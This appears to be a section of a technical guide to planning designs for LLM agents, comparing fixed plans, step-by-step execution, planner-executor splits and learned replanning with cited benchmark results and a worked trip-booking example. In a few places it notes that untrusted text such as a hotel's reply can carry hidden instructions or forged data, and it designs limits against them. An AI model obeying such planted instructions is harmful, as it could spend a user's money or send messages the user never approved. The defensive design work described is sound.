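Most agents need more than one of the four capabilities, but rarely all of them for the whole task, so the developer has to decide which to use for each part. For example, an agent can collect prices with a fixed script, choose a hotel step by step, and rewrite its plan only if the trip no longer fits the budget.

### Six questions about the task

1. Can the model know the steps in advance? If so, a fixed plan or script is enough and costs the least. If not, the agent has to react to results. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReAcTree*, tested agents on household tasks without telling them where objects were. A method that wrote the complete plan first succeeded in at most 1% of tasks with each of seven models.
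2. Do the results reveal errors? If failed calls return clear errors, the agent can keep a whole plan and revise it after a failure. In most of the comparisons by Otani and colleagues, this was about as accurate as working step by step. If errors look like normal results, the developer needs to add checks, because agents often accept plausible wrong data.
3. Can the agent reset its actions? If so, it can safely use trace-back in the environment, which clearly helped on copies of websites. If not, it should compare alternatives before acting and leave irreversible actions until last.
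4. Does the agent read untrusted data? If so, it should write its plan first, and a program should restrict recipients and amounts. A fixed plan alone stopped few attacks that used forged data.
5. Who has to approve the actions? A person needs a plan short enough to read, with amounts and dates, and a new request when a revision goes beyond what they allowed. If nobody reviews the plan, the program's limits have to be stricter.
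6. What is the budget? A whole plan with revision after failures needs few model calls. Search is worth its cost only if the task is valuable and the agent can reliably tell good results from bad ones.

The answers can conflict. For example, an unfamiliar website is a reason to use step modification, but the untrusted text on it is a reason to use a fixed plan. The developer should first rule out designs using the answers about resets, untrusted data and approval, because these concern harm that a higher success rate may not make up for. The developer should then test the remaining designs on a sample of real tasks, since models are poor at choosing a planning mode for themselves.

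### A plan on top, single steps underneath

In a common combination, a planner divides the task into sub-goals and an executor works on one sub-goal at a time, choosing each action after seeing the last result. The executor can deal with a small problem, such as a full hotel, without changing the rest of the plan. A trigger returns control to the planner. Before any action that the agent can't undo, the program saves a checkpoint if one would help, or asks for approval.

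In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured what the planner adds, using Llama-3.3-70B as both planner and executor on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks.

| Planner | Success with an untrained executor | Success with a trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

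Adding written reasoning to both roles raised the best result to 57.6%.

The trained executor performed much worse with the untrained planner, probably because the planner didn't know the websites and wrote misleading plans. To train the planner, a language model read successful trajectories and wrote a matching plan for each. GPT-4o then produced 15,000 more examples in the same style.

Revising the plan added 10 to 15 points. One reason is that a new plan can include what the agent has just learned. If the task is to follow a project's top contributor, the first plan can only include a step to find that person, but the next can give the name. Some of the gain may also come from the planner's extra training on revised plans. Erdogan and colleagues accept that calling the planner after every action is inefficient, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

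ReAcTree doesn't write all its sub-goals at the start. Each sub-goal has its own agent, which can act, reason, or split the sub-goal into smaller ones. When it splits a sub-goal, it also chooses how to run the parts:

- A sequence runs them in order and stops at the first failure.
- A fallback tries them in order and stops at the first success.
- A parallel group runs them all, whatever happens to each one, and succeeds if most of them do.

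For the trip, booking a room could be a fallback with the Station Hotel first and the Park Hotel second.

With Qwen 2.5 72B, ReAcTree completed 61% of 100 household tasks and ReAct completed 31%. Both had stored examples and a shared record of where objects were. ReAcTree completed only 46% when it could use nothing but sequences, and adding fallbacks raised this to 61%. Adding parallel groups as well made no difference with this model.

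The benefit also depended on the model. Without the stored examples or the shared record, ReAcTree scored 31% to ReAct's 13% with the 72B model, but only 2% to ReAct's 7% with a 7B model. Small models may handle the extra structure poorly. That would be consistent with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who gained only five points from ReAcTree with an 8B model before they added search.

ReAcTree was also slower than ReAct. With a 70B model, it averaged 199 seconds on 19 tasks that all the compared systems solved, while ReAct averaged 109. ReAcTree also can't revise a badly chosen sub-goal. Bad sub-goals caused only 4 of the 39 failures that Choi and colleagues examined, but one that includes a payment could be expensive.

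### Disagreements between planner and executor

Splitting an agent into a planner and an executor creates a new way to fail, because the two can interpret the same situation differently. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had both parts fill in a short form about the state of a game, such as which objects were present, and used a program to compare the forms. Their answers contradicted each other at least once in 85% of failed runs.

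That figure doesn't prove that disagreements caused the failures, because disagreements were common in general. Even when GPT-5.6-sol played both parts, they disagreed at 42% of handovers. A test in which the program gave both parts the true state provides stronger evidence. Success rose from 47% to 84% for one pair of models, although the true state would also have corrected mistakes that the two parts shared. On another game, having the parts discuss only their contradictions, with no outside information, raised success from 39% to 54%.

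The same experiments cast doubt on letting the executor decide when to ask for a new plan. GPT-5.6-sol handed back impossible sub-goals in only 0.4% of cases when it lacked the relevant facts about the state, compared with 94.5% when it had them. Developers should therefore have a program check for blocked sub-goals where possible, and give the planner and executor the same record of the facts.

Developers must also decide which part should get the stronger model. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the sizes of the planner, the executor and the memory manager. A larger planner improved success on web tasks about as much as enlarging all three, while a larger executor helped somewhat less and a larger memory manager much less. Training only the planner raised average success from 27.4% to 35.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only from 35.2% to 35.8% with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.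 Aghzal and colleagues found that poor execution was the main limit for gpt-5-nano, so it makes sense to check which part causes most failures before paying for a larger model. The three-part design in *Planner Matters!* also needs three model calls per step.

### Learning when a plan is worth its cost

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, trained one model to decide for itself when to write a new plan. At each step, it could either write a plan and then act, or act on the plan it already had. In their framework, a new plan is worthwhile if

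$$\text{expected gain} > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

Planning takes text and time, and changing course too often does harm. The model doesn't calculate these quantities, but training rewards decisions that balance them well.

They first tested an untrained 70B model on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and then trained an 8B model to play it.

| Model | When it planned | Game score | Tokens written |
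|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained without plans | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained to choose | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step scored hardly better than never planning, although the model wrote about 70 times as much text. In a second game, which involved finding a route through a partly hidden network, agents that planned at every step went back and forth the most. The best interval between plans varied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network game with few or no plans. These results are about how often to write out a new plan, so they don't show that an agent should ignore new information between plans.

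When asked to plan only when necessary, the untrained model tended to plan either always or never. The 8B model therefore first learned from 1,024 games in which the larger model planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, and then improved through reinforcement learning. Without the first stage, the model that could plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 scored by a model that never planned.

The trained agent was also better at following plans that people wrote. With human plans, it collected diamonds, the game's final goal, in a run that came after about 20 attempts. It never collected them on its own. When the researchers penalized long plans during training, the agent planned less and scored about the same. Planning less saves money, but it leaves a person with less to read or correct.

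*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a system that learns how many actions to carry out before looking at the environment again. It can choose one, two, four or eight actions, with a limit on the number of decisions. In one puzzle, it looked again right after a risky push that it couldn't undo, then made several safe moves without looking. Across seven settings, it scored 3.1 to 15.6 points higher than the best fixed interval and made fewer decisions.

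The fixed-interval runs used a model trained to vary its interval, which may have put them at a disadvantage. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model from before that training scored 34.4% with a fixed interval, close to PACE's 35.9%. Prompting was again unreliable. Letting GPT-5.6-Terra choose its own interval raised its score on Sokoban from 43.8% to 57.8% but lowered its score on a set of short science tasks from 58.2% to 46.3%.

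Training such a model is a lot of work for a single product. Most developers can instead write triggers for the events that matter in their task.

### An agent for the trip

Suppose that the hotels allow free cancellation, while cancelling the train costs 30. The trip's steps are mostly known, some errors are visible, the bookings cost money and the hotel's text is untrusted. This favors a short plan with a few triggers:

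1. Look up Tuesday's rooms and train.
2. Reserve a room.
3. Buy the train ticket.
4. Email the itinerary.

The planner writes this plan from the request alone. A program then does the lookups, which are harmless, and shows the user the plan with current prices. The user approves any Tuesday room and train for up to 300 in total, and an email to the named colleague.

The executor chooses the room, because a hotel's reply may need interpretation. It can only book a room or report a problem, so hidden instructions in a reply can't make it send an email. The program adds up the costs, buys the train ticket and fills in the email. It holds the email back if a booking number is missing or a date is wrong.

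The agent revises its plan if no available room and train together cost 300 or less, or if a confirmation has the wrong date. The planner receives only prices, dates and whether each booking succeeded. Any plan outside the approved range needs a new approval. A developer could also have the agent reconsider its plan when a better option appears, such as a cheaper train. *Adaptive Interactive Navigation of Quadruped Robots using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that reconsiders its plan when it sees a useful new object, as well as after failures.

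| Case | Planner calls | Executor calls | Approvals | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 260 |
| A: first hotel full, another at 170 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 290 |
| B: Tuesday rooms cost at least 190 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 250 |
| C: room at 140 disappears | 2 | 2 | 2 | 250 |

In case A, the executor tries the Station Hotel and then the Park Hotel. The plan and the approval remain valid. ReAct would need six model calls here, one for each of its five actions and one for the final answer.

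In case B, the lookup shows that Tuesday would cost at least 310. The planner moves the trip to Wednesday, and the program looks up the new prices before asking the user anything. The user therefore sees one request, which should make clear that the day has changed and why.

In case C, the user approves Tuesday, but the room becomes unavailable before the executor can reserve it. The planner proposes Wednesday, and the user has to approve again. Because the agent hasn't bought the train ticket yet, it has nothing to cancel, and the trip costs 250 instead of 280.

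If the train sells out after the agent has reserved a room, the agent still needs trace-back, but it should keep the room until the user has decided about Wednesday.

Booking the refundable item first is only a rule of thumb. Suppose the room booking fails with probability $q_r$ and costs $c_r$ to cancel, and the train has $q_t$ and $c_t$. If the failures are independent and either one forces the agent to cancel the other booking, the expected fees are

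$$\text{room first: } (1-q_r)\,q_t\,c_r, \qquad \text{train first: } (1-q_t)\,q_r\,c_t.$$

If the room can be cancelled for free, booking it first has an expected cancellation fee of zero. But suppose the room costs 10 to cancel and is unavailable 1% of the time, while the train costs 30 to cancel and is full 20% of the time. The expected fee is then 1.98 with the room first and 0.24 with the train first. Booking the train first is better, even though it costs more to cancel, because it is much more likely to be full.

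### When a script is enough

Now suppose the user only wants to know what the trip would cost on each day, and will book it themselves. The agent needs four lookups, one for a room and one for a train on both Tuesday and Wednesday. No result changes which lookups it needs, and it can safely repeat any of them.

In one call, a model can write a script that looks up the four prices and prints the two totals. There is nothing for the user to approve or the agent to cancel. If a website is down, the script can report the missing price, and the user can run it again later. A planner, an executor and a set of triggers would add overhead without making the prices more accurate.
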